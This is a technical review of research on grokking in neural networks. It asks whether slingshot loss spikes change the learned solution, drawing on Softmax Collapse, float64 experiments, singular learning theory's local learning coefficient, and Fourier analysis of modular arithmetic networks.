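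Several groups have also seen shallow networks grok with squared loss and no regularization. Under squared loss, a logit that overshoots its target raises the loss, so the network cannot keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports, however, that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

### Slingshots as an escape from Softmax Collapse

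*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* proposes that slingshots help by keeping a network from collapsing completely. In a complete collapse, every training example has lost its correct-class gradient, and useful learning stops. A slingshot moves the weights far enough that some examples are no longer fitted with near certainty. Their gradients return, and the network can learn again until the next collapse.

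The paper offers this as a conjecture, but it fits several later findings. It would explain why accuracy rises in steps, because each spike would open a limited period of learning. It would also explain why random jumps did nearly as well as slingshots on sparse parity, if any large enough displacement restores the gradients. However, that network used weight decay, and it is unknown whether its examples had collapsed. Finally, it would explain why weight decay, fixed-length features and StableMax all make slingshots unnecessary, since each helps keep the gradients from disappearing.

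Liu and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the spikes repeatedly perturb training and let it resume in another region of the loss surface, where it may find flatter solutions that generalize better. If so, even a network that never collapsed could gain from being moved. On the rescue view, a slingshot only repairs damage from rounding errors, so a network with accurate gradients should do at least as well without it.

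The two views imply different results for training without the collapse. If the rescue view is right, removing the rounding error should stop the spikes and leave grokking intact.

However, test accuracy did not recover after the collapse in the paper's MLP runs on modular addition, either because no slingshot occurred or because none was enough to restart learning.

### Whether grokking survives in float64

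With weight decay, it clearly does. The table gives the mean final test accuracy over three to five seeds per setting in Barron and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1.

| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Corrected, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
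| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

Using float64 at ε = 10⁻⁸ removed the repeated spikes, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy with float64 dropped slightly at ε = 10⁻¹⁶, where the margins reach the float64 cliff. The float32 results vary by about five percentage points between seeds, so the table supports the claim that grokking can occur without slingshots more strongly than the claim that slingshots lower final accuracy.

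The pattern held on three more tasks at ε = 10⁻¹²: addition modulo 113 with λ = 1, and a² + b² and a³ + b modulo 97 with λ = 0.2. In each case, the standard float32 loss spiked, while float64 and the corrected loss led to 100% test accuracy.

These results don't fully answer Thilak and colleagues, whose claim is about training *without* weight decay. There, the evidence is thinner and points in different directions:

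- **Modular division:** Liu and colleagues report test accuracy only for runs that had spikes, not for those in which float64 removed them.
- **Addition modulo 113:** in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, float64 only delayed the collapse, and with 40% of the equations the network did not grok in either format.
- **a² + b² modulo 97:** Barron and colleagues' corrected loss removed the spike and took test accuracy to 85%, without any regularization.

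The last of these is the best counterexample so far to the claim that unregularized networks need slingshots, because it uses Adam and ordinary cross-entropy and removes only the rounding error. But it doesn't quite match the disputed case. These networks were well on their way to generalizing by step 1,250, before the first spike, while Thilak and colleagues' network was still at chance after tens of thousands of steps.

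One result goes against the rescue view. In the experiment that held the weight norm at 68, networks grokked in float32 but did not grok in float64 in the time allowed. This isn't evidence for slingshots either, because a slingshot is defined by a surge in the weight norm, which could not happen with the norm fixed.

### One way out of a stalled solution

Slingshots are not necessary for grokking in general, since networks grok without them when something else keeps the logits from growing or the gradients from vanishing. They are not sufficient either. Some of Thilak and colleagues' runs had slingshots and never grokked, and in Barron and colleagues' runs a spike undid much of the generalization.

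The best-supported interpretation is that a slingshot is one of several ways to restart useful learning in a network that has already fitted its training data. It is unreliable because the size and timing of the jump depend on when the gradients happen to return. Weight decay and ⊥Grad have the same effect earlier and more predictably.

Slingshots may still be necessary for grokking in the specific setting where Thilak and colleagues found them. To settle this, someone could repeat their division run with Barron and colleagues' corrected loss, keeping ε at 10⁻⁸ and weight decay at zero, and record test accuracy for at least 500,000 steps. If the network groks in about the same number of steps without spikes, the slingshots were only undoing the effects of a rounding error. If test accuracy stays at chance, the slingshots contribute something that accurate gradients do not.

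## What would make a training stage a change in the learned solution

A slingshot is a stage transition in the sense that the training curve passes quickly from one regime to another. Whether the network's solution also changes depends on what counts as a solution. A single point in weight space is too narrow a definition, because the weights change at every step and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, instead compares regions of weight space by their probability given the data.

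### Free energy

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. After n training examples, the posterior density at weights w is proportional to

prior(w) · e^(−n·L(w))

where L(w) is the average loss per example. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of this quantity's total over the region, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. For large n,

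F ≈ n·L + LLC·log n + c

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the region's complexity. The last term, c, contains everything that barely changes with n, including the effect of the prior.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only logarithmically. With little data, a simple region that fits poorly can hold most of the posterior. As n grows, a more complex region with a lower loss can overtake it. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, describes the posterior as jumping from one neighborhood to another. This jump is a Bayesian phase transition, and changing the prior's settings can also cause one. Watanabe adds that the posterior does not always favor the region that generalizes best, and that these jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

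### What the LLC measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. For small δ, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum is roughly proportional to δ^LLC.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) illustrates this with two losses, each with two weights. For w₁² + w₂², the good weights, those with loss below δ, form a disc of area πδ, so the LLC is 1. The loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is degenerate, meaning the weights can move in some directions without raising it. It is zero along both axes, and its LLC is 1/4. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the good area is about 8·δ^(1/4). Lowering δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the disc's area 10,000-fold but the second area only about tenfold, from 0.76 to 0.08.

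At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, the LLC is d/2. It is lower in neural networks, where many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated error halves.

### A switch from pentagon to hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network for which theory gives both the loss and the LLC. The network has 18 parameters and is trained to compress six input numbers into two and reconstruct all six. It represents each input by an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

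The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, 0.04819 compared with 0.06874. Its only free direction is a rotation of the whole figure, so the other 17 directions affect the loss and the LLC is 17/2, or 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, which adds three free directions and lowers the LLC to 7.

The values of c are 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, whose larger weights are less probable under the prior. The formula then gives:

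| Training examples n | F, pentagon | F, hexagon | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 34 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 | Even |
| 800 | 105.4 | 101.7 | 39 to 1 for the hexagon |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon |

Each new example favors the hexagon by about 0.02, and the pentagon's advantage in complexity, 1.5·log n, grows too slowly to offset this. Without c, the switch would come at about 445 examples, so c matters at this scale. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the actual posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples. The odds are rough because the formula is an approximation for large n.

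### Transitions during training

Chen and colleagues call it a "dynamical transition" when a training run stays near one critical point of the loss (where the gradient is zero) and later reaches another without stopping at a third. When they trained the same network with SGD, the loss had plateaus separated by sudden drops. The plateaus matched the polygon solutions that organize the posterior, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop.

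They stress that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation. They never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 training examples, where the formula gives odds of 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon. A strong posterior preference is evidently not enough to move the weights, perhaps because the two regions are far apart or a ridge of high loss separates them.

They do propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed, and was inconclusive for those two.

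The hypothesis is awkward to apply to grokking. It works most naturally when the new solution has a lower loss and a higher LLC, because as n grows, the loss term increasingly favors the new solution while the LLC term increasingly favors the old one. In grokking, both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, and the one that generalizes is supposed to be simpler. The simpler solution then has the lower free energy at every large n, so any switch would have to come from c.

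*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which solution the posterior favors from the question of when training moves between solutions. In a small network with squared activations, trained on addition modulo 53, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose to a peak and then declined, while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy stayed the same.

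Their formulas are less convincing than this measurement. For the 1,024 hidden units they used, the formulas give the memorizing solution an LLC of at most about 27,000 and a generic generalizing solution about 81,000, the reverse of the measured order. The first figure treats the hidden layer as frozen, so the two aren't really comparable, and the second would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units. For now, the claim that generalizing solutions have a lower LLC rests on the measured curves.

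### The argument from optimizer state

Cullen and colleagues also warn against treating training time as sample size. The dataset is fixed in a grokking run, so the posterior is the same at step 100 and at step 100,000. Strictly speaking, no event during the run can be a Bayesian phase transition. It can at most correspond to a difference between regions of the posterior.

The posterior depends on the data, the prior and the loss, but not on Adam's first-moment estimate m, second-moment estimate v, decay rate β2 or constant ε. If an event occurs in one run but not in another that differs only in these quantities, the posterior cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both runs. The event is therefore not itself a Bayesian transition. This applies to slingshots, since a larger ε can remove them.

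Computing the loss in float64 also eliminates slingshots, but extending the argument to this case takes one more step because float32 and float64 give slightly different losses. In float32, the loss is exactly zero throughout a region where the true loss is tiny, and the LLC of the float32 loss there would be zero. But at a realistic sample size, this difference barely affects the posterior. Softmax Collapse changes the loss on one example by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Over the 4,656 training equations in half of the table for division modulo 97, this adds up to less than 0.0003, which changes the relative probability of two weight settings by less than 0.03%.

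The argument does not apply to every training setting. Weight decay acts much like a prior that favors small weights, so changing it can change the posterior. If slingshots disappear under stronger weight decay, that is therefore little evidence for or against their being Bayesian transitions. The learning rate and batch size are borderline cases, because SGD with constant noise can behave approximately like sampling from a version of the posterior, and these settings control how spread out the samples are.

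### A spike can still move the weights

An optimizer malfunction can still move the weights from one solution to another. The posterior ranks the solutions, but which of them training reaches depends on the optimizer. Suppose two solutions to the division task fit equally well, and their LLCs differ by 10. With 4,656 examples, and ignoring c, the simpler one has more than 10³⁶ times the posterior probability of the other. A network could still stay at the more complex one for 100,000 steps if ordinary updates never crossed the loss barrier between them. A slingshot raises the loss to the level of guessing, which might be enough to cross it.

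There is good evidence that the optimizer affects which solution training reaches. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy, even though training loss fell to zero in most runs. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that SGD tends to learn the simplest features that fit the data, while Adam learns a richer set.

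*Watch Your Step* (2026) gives a mathematical version for networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. It proves that under some learning-rate schedules, including a constant rate when that power is above 2, the solutions Adam favors depend on the path it takes, and no single function of the weights describes them on every path. It also finds that β2 alone sets the leading term in how fast the loss falls, although β2 does not appear in the posterior.

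None of this shows that slingshots in particular move networks between solutions.

### Two runs from the same weights

A thought experiment separates the trigger from the result. Two runs start from copies of the same network late in training, with the same weights and data and with m set to zero. They differ only in v. For every weight, √v is 10⁻⁸ in run A and 10⁻⁶ in run B. Both runs use η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.98 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

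A gradient of 10⁻⁷ then raises m to 10⁻⁸ in both runs. The weight moves by about 0.00037 in run A and about 0.00001 in run B, a 37-fold difference. If this happens to thousands of weights at once, the loss may spike in run A and stay near zero in run B.

Before the step, everything the posterior says about the two networks is the same, including the free energy and LLC of the region they occupy. The difference in v caused the spike. What the spike *did* depends on where the runs go afterward:

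- If run A recovers and its network matches the one in run B, the spike was only an instability.
- If run A settles on a different solution and run B never gets there, the spike carried the network to it.
- If both runs reach the new solution but run A gets there sooner, the spike sped up a change that was already going to happen.

Late jumps in test accuracy fit both of the last two outcomes, so a single run with a spike and a jump is hard to interpret. One pair of runs wouldn't be enough either, since the result could depend on the particular weights that were copied.

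### Four cases and how to tell them apart

A loss curve cannot distinguish the following cases by itself, and they need different evidence.

| Case | Held-out predictions | Internal features | LLC after recovery | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spike returns to the same solution | Same answers as before | Same structure, perhaps rotated or reordered | Close to its earlier value | Differences fade as training recovers |
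| A spike ends in a different solution | Different answers | New structure | Often settles at a new value | Differences outlast the recovery |
| The solution changes without a spike | Different answers, sometimes only on unusual inputs | New structure | Often moves to a new plateau | Lasts until another solution replaces it |
| A norm surge rescales the logits | Same answers, different confidence | Same structure, perhaps at a different scale | The estimate can fall anyway | Lasts as long as the logits keep their new scale |

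A norm surge can accompany any of the other three, so the last row describes a run in which nothing else happens.

#### Held-out predictions

Accuracy is a better guide here than test loss, because rescaling the logits alone can change the loss. One can test for pure rescaling by checking whether multiplying all the old logits by a single factor gives the new ones, apart from a constant added to every class, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

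In Liu and colleagues' modular division run, accuracy rose with each spike. Rescaling alone cannot explain this rise, but a restart of gradual learning could.

Testing on ordinary examples can fail to reveal a change in the learned solution. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones.

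#### Internal features

Large changes in the weights or features are not enough to show that a network has learned a new solution. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, rotating the pentagon formed by the weight vectors changes almost every weight but leaves the output the same. So when they compared samples from the posterior, they used a distance measure that ignores rotations and the order of the vectors. A comparison of the network before and after a slingshot needs a similar correction, or a direct test of how the network computes its answers.

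This kind of evidence is most useful when the change doesn't show in the overall loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss by individual example and by direction of movement in weight space, and finds many sudden improvements. The overall curve stays smooth because these improvements happen at different times and average out.

#### LLC after recovery

Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the estimated LLC to divide a three-million-parameter language model's training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. Later it learned common phrases, and then a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the text. They found no significant change in the last stage, so a boundary in the LLC curve justifies looking for a new solution but doesn't prove there is one. The LLC also fell during some stages, which they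 say existing theories don't fully explain.

The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and with cross-entropy a network that fits its data has no finite minimum to reach. In practice, researchers apply Lau and colleagues' estimator to whatever weights training has produced. It samples weights nearby and computes

estimated LLC = (n/log n) · (average loss nearby − loss at the starting point)

A spike would badly distort this measurement, so the comparison should use weights from before the spike and after the loss has recovered, with the same sampling settings for both. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) points out that the measured value can differ from the theoretical one and can depend on how tightly the sampler stays near its starting point.

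A norm surge could make the LLC estimate misleading by lowering it while every prediction stays the same. If a network's logits double from 4, 0 and 0 to 8, 0 and 0, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin falls about 50-fold. The logits also respond twice as strongly to changes in the features, but this offsets only a factor of four. The same disturbance to the features therefore raises the loss less than before, and the estimated LLC may fall. Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates don't affect the LLC, but that result doesn't apply here, because such changes only describe the same network differently, and doubling the logits makes the network more confident.

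#### Persistence

A new solution should persist after the disturbance that produced it has passed. At β2 = 0.98, a spike's contribution to Adam's second-moment estimate v falls below 1% of its initial size after about 230 steps, but at β2 = 0.999 this takes about 4,600. Differences that disappear within that time may only reflect the optimizer's recovery. A stricter test would continue training from the recovered weights with a fresh optimizer state and a lower learning rate, and check whether the new predictions persist.

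A change in the learned solution doesn't have to be permanent. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes networks that learn one way of solving a task and later replace it with another, and attributes this to a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity that shifts over training. Comparing a run that spikes with an otherwise identical run that doesn't is more informative than checking whether a change lasts for a fixed time, because it shows whether the network would have made the same change without the spike.

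## Measurements of networks before and after a slingshot

Most measurements of networks around slingshots record how far the weights or features move. Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) and Fourier analysis of networks trained on modular arithmetic give more direct evidence about the learned solution.

### How fast the features change

For their division run, Thilak and colleagues recorded how much each Transformer layer's output h changed in a single training step:

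|hₜ₊₁ − hₜ| / |hₜ|

In both layers, this ratio was low while the last layer's norm grew, then jumped when the growth stopped. The jumps suggest that the network's internal representation was changing at that point.

Step size partly explains the jump. Updates as large as those Liu and colleagues measured at a spike would change the features quickly even if the network learned nothing. The ratio also doesn't measure net change, so it would stay high if the features swung back and forth between two states.

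Features can also change a lot over many steps while the ratio stays low. Liu and colleagues found that the mean feature grows rapidly before a spike, which could be consistent with the quiet growth phase in the division run. Suppose the features double in length every 370 steps, about the fastest rate that the feedback loop of Numerical Feature Inflation allows with ten classes and Adam's default ε. They then change by only 0.2% per step, which would be hard to see on a plot scaled to fit the jump. Comparing the features late in one plateau with those late in the next would show the net change over a cycle.

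### How far the weights turn

Thilak and colleagues' second measurement compares the direction of the weights w at step t with their direction at initialization:

1 − (wₜ·w₀) / (|wₜ|·|w₀|)

This distance is 0 if the weights have only changed in length and 1 if they have become perpendicular to their starting direction. It ignores length, so the surge in the weight norm during a slingshot doesn't directly affect it.

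In every run on modular addition, multiplication and division, the last layer turned away from its starting direction faster than the earlier layers did. The earlier layers turned much further in the runs with slingshots, but these runs also had a smaller ε and therefore larger ordinary steps late in training.

Random movement increases the distance too. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a random displacement is almost perpendicular to the initial weights. A displacement as long as the initial weight vector raises the distance to 0.29, and one three times as long raises it to 0.68. Reordering the hidden units also increases the distance without changing any output. A large distance therefore means the weights have moved far, possibly to another version of the same solution.

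### Curvature along the update

If u is the optimizer's step and H is the Hessian, the curvature along the step is

uᵀHu / |u|²

Thilak and colleagues saw brief peaks in this measure of curvature on four arithmetic tasks and took them as evidence of an instability. The later fall in curvature is more relevant to the learned solution, since it means that training reached a flat region again. That region could be the old one or a new one, because under cross-entropy the loss is flat around any network that is confident and correct on its training data.

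The peak isn't enough to explain the rise in the loss either. Curvature could have caused the spike only if, at the last step before the loss went up, the curvature term ½·uᵀHu outweighed the downhill term gᵀu, where g is the gradient. A test would have to measure both terms at that step.

### What returns to its earlier level

After a spike, the mean feature and the logits fall back while the weight norms stay about the same. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the large update breaks an alignment between each layer's weights and the patterns in its inputs.

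If they are right, the layers before the classifier reorganize to some extent at each spike. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly. One could test it by checking how closely each layer's inputs match the directions that the layer amplifies most, before and after a spike.

The fall in the logits may only remove the shared offset that Numerical Feature Inflation added, so it is not by itself a sign of a new solution. For example, logits of −480, −500 and −500 give the same probabilities as 20, 0 and 0.

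Test accuracy is clearer evidence that something changed. It rose with the spikes in Liu and colleagues' division run and fell sharply in Barron and colleagues' runs on a² + b². But accuracy doesn't show whether the network found a new method or applied its old one better or worse.

### The LLC across a slingshot

The only direct estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) across a slingshot appear to come from the small sparse-parity network, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. The LLC and the test loss were both high before the slingshot and lower immediately after it. This match is informative because the LLC estimate uses only the weights and the training data. One would expect both to fall if the slingshot moved the network from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler one that generalizes.

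The run with optimizer resets, which started from the same random seed, ended with a higher LLC as well as a higher test loss.

The published evidence consists of these two runs, which are a weak basis for a general claim about grokking. The study reports that the LLC tends to fall after a slingshot, but its comparison of 100 runs covered test loss, not the LLC. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a multi-seed study of a network with about 12,000 parameters, found that conclusions from single seeds can mislead and that the seed interacts with the numerical environment. This interaction is a particular concern here because rounding errors can trigger slingshots.

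The study did not estimate the LLC for hinge loss because it would always be zero. Around a network that meets every margin, the loss is exactly zero, so the volume of low-loss weights doesn't shrink as the loss tolerance tightens. The LLC would therefore be the same for a memorizing network and a generalizing one.

#### How norm growth can lower the estimate

How much a norm surge alone can lower the LLC estimate depends on the sampler's settings. One setting, B, multiplies the loss and is n/log n in the standard formula, where n is the number of training examples. Another, γ, pulls the sampler back toward its starting point. In a direction where the loss is quadratic with curvature a, the contribution to the estimate is

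½ · B·a / (B·a + γ)

Without the pull, every curved direction would contribute ½, however slight its curvature. With the pull, nearly flat directions contribute almost nothing.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used B = 2 and γ = 5 to estimate the LLC during grokking on addition modulo 53. With roughly 1,120 training pairs, n/log n would be about 160. The table shows what one direction contributes at each value of B, with γ = 5.

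| Curvature a | B = 2 | B = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

Doubling a network's logits from 4, 0 and 0 to 8, 0 and 0 lowers the curvature for disturbances to the features about 12-fold, or roughly one row of the table. If a direction starts with a curvature of 1, its contribution to the estimate falls from 0.14 to about 0.02 at B = 2, but only from 0.48 to about 0.36 at B = 160. When B is small, the estimate can therefore mostly reflect the network's confidence.

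Changes in the weight norm may also explain the sparse-parity results. The slingshot raised the norm, which could have lowered the estimate. The run with resets had much smaller spikes, so its norm may have grown less and left the estimate higher.

The fall in test loss is harder to explain this way, because larger logits raise the loss on wrong answers. A simple control would be to take the weights from just before the slingshot, scale up the last layer until the logits are as large as they are afterward, and estimate the LLC again. If this reproduces the drop in LLC, we don't need to assume a new solution to explain it.

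#### Measurements taken during a spike

An LLC estimate taken in the middle of a spike is not meaningful, because the weights are far from a minimum. If the loss at the starting point is 4.6 and the sampler drifts downhill to an average of 4.5, the estimate with B = 160 is −16. The LLC itself can't be negative, so this estimate reflects only the drop in loss during sampling.

Estimating the LLC takes some care even away from spikes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring it "extremely non-trivial" and reports tuning all the sampler's settings for stability. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* chose its settings with a grid search and took checkpoints every 250 steps from a single seed. At that spacing, a short spike can fall between two checkpoints, or a checkpoint can land during it.

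#### What the resets reveal about the cause

Even if the LLC fell because the network reached a simpler solution, that would not identify what triggered the slingshot. A rounding error, weight decay or a slow second-moment estimate v could each produce a large step, and the LLC afterward depends only on where training ends up.

The run with resets is more useful for this question because the resets changed the optimizer state directly. It resembles the thought experiment with two copies of a network that differ only in v, and it ended differently, which suggests that the optimizer state affected which solution training reached. But the optimizer was reset several times, and each reset changed the later steps as well as the spike. The run might also have reached the lower LLC eventually, in which case the slingshots only made that happen sooner.

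### The LLC in runs that grok without slingshots

A falling LLC is not specific to slingshots. Cullen and colleagues saw the LLC rise and then fall during grokking, averaged over 100 random seeds, which is much stronger evidence than one pair of runs. They used squared loss, which rules out Softmax Collapse, and their explanation of the decline doesn't involve loss spikes. The LLC can apparently fall through ordinary training steps, so a drop after a slingshot doesn't show that the slingshot was necessary.

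Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It rose and fell with the LLC until the network had generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace went up.

Curvature and complexity can move in opposite directions. For example, if a loss with two weights has curvatures 1 and 1, the trace is 2 and the LLC is 1. If the curvatures change to 5 and 0, the trace rises to 5, but the LLC falls to ½ because the loss now depends on only one direction. This is another reason not to treat Thilak and colleagues' curvature peaks as evidence of a more or less complex solution.

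The LLC doesn't identify a particular solution either. Cullen and colleagues found that wider networks ended with a higher LLC even though networks of all the widths generalized. Comparing a network before and after a slingshot avoids this problem because its architecture stays the same.

### Fourier structure with and without grokking

Networks that learn modular addition often place the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 97, a frequency k gives the number a the angle 2πka/97. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums that differ by a multiple of 97 land on the same point of the circle. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* found that a trained network used only a few such frequencies. If the energy in a network's weights is concentrated in a few frequencies, the network has probably learned this method.

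In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) used this to compare networks that had loss spikes but ended with different solutions. They trained a two-layer Transformer on addition modulo 97 using AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay. When they trained it on a random half of the addition table, the network grokked, its loss spiked during training, and a few frequencies dominated at the end.

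They then changed only how they divided the table into training and test sets. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a random split often puts a + b in the training set and b + a in the test set. In the new split, both always went into the same set. The training set was the same size, but it included a + b or b + a for only 50% of the pairs of numbers, compared with about 75% in a random split.

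In ten runs with different seeds and splits, the networks never generalized. The loss still spiked, but the Fourier energy was much less concentrated than in the network that grokked. When Tian and colleagues separated more of the pairs, grokking gradually returned.

This is good evidence that spikes don't produce the Fourier solution on their own. The training data have to contain enough information for the network to reach that solution. The evidence doesn't show that spikes are useless when the data are sufficient, since the network that grokked also had spikes. Tian and colleagues compared finished networks, so their results also don't show whether the frequencies became more concentrated at any particular spike.

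These spikes may not have been slingshots. Tian and colleagues identified them from the training loss, which was still about 0.0002 when the network that grokked approached 99% validation accuracy. Softmax Collapse requires a residual probability r below 6 × 10⁻⁸. Unless a few uncertain examples made up nearly all of the loss, most examples were far above that threshold, and the spikes may have had another cause.

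*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained two MLPs and a Transformer on a task with 97 numbers, using the best weight decay setting for each, and found sparse Fourier representations in the embeddings of all three after they had grokked. In one model, the five strongest frequencies held 75.6% of the energy, compared with about 10% if it were spread evenly. These measurements come from one seed, and because they were taken at the end of the run, they don't show when the structure formed.

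*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) instead analyzed how the weights change during training. For addition modulo 97, it found frequencies of about 25 to 26 in these changes, close to one that earlier work had found in a trained network. If this structure builds up gradually, a spike might help the network use a solution it has already begun to form. Tracking these frequencies every few steps around a slingshot would show whether they strengthen at the spike or before it.

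### Low-loss paths between solutions

Another way to compare two networks is to measure the loss along a path between their weights. Tian and colleagues searched for curved paths between pairs of independently trained networks that had both learned modular addition. In ten repetitions, they found paths along which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. Solutions from different random seeds can evidently belong to the same connected low-loss region.

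This weakens the idea that a network must cross a high barrier to reach a better solution, but doesn't refute it, because both ends of each path were networks that already generalized. The relevant path for a slingshot runs from the weights before the spike to the weights after the loss recovers, and nobody seems to have published measurements along that path.

The simplest version would follow a straight line. If w₀ and w₁ are the weights before and after the slingshot, one would measure the loss at

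(1 − s)·w₀ + s·w₁

for values of s between 0 and 1. If the training loss stayed low all along the line, the slingshot would have ended in the same connected region, even though the loss was high during the spike. The network could still have learned something new, because a low-loss region of the *training* data can contain both memorizing and generalizing solutions. The test would therefore need to record held-out accuracy along the line too.

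A high loss on the line would be harder to interpret. In a model that multiplies its input by x·y, with loss (x·y − 1)², the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) compute the same function with zero loss. The loss is 0.32 halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), but it stays at zero along the curve x·y = 1, which also joins them. A barrier on the straight line can thus separate two copies of the same solution, so the test would also need a search for curved paths and a comparison of what the two networks compute.
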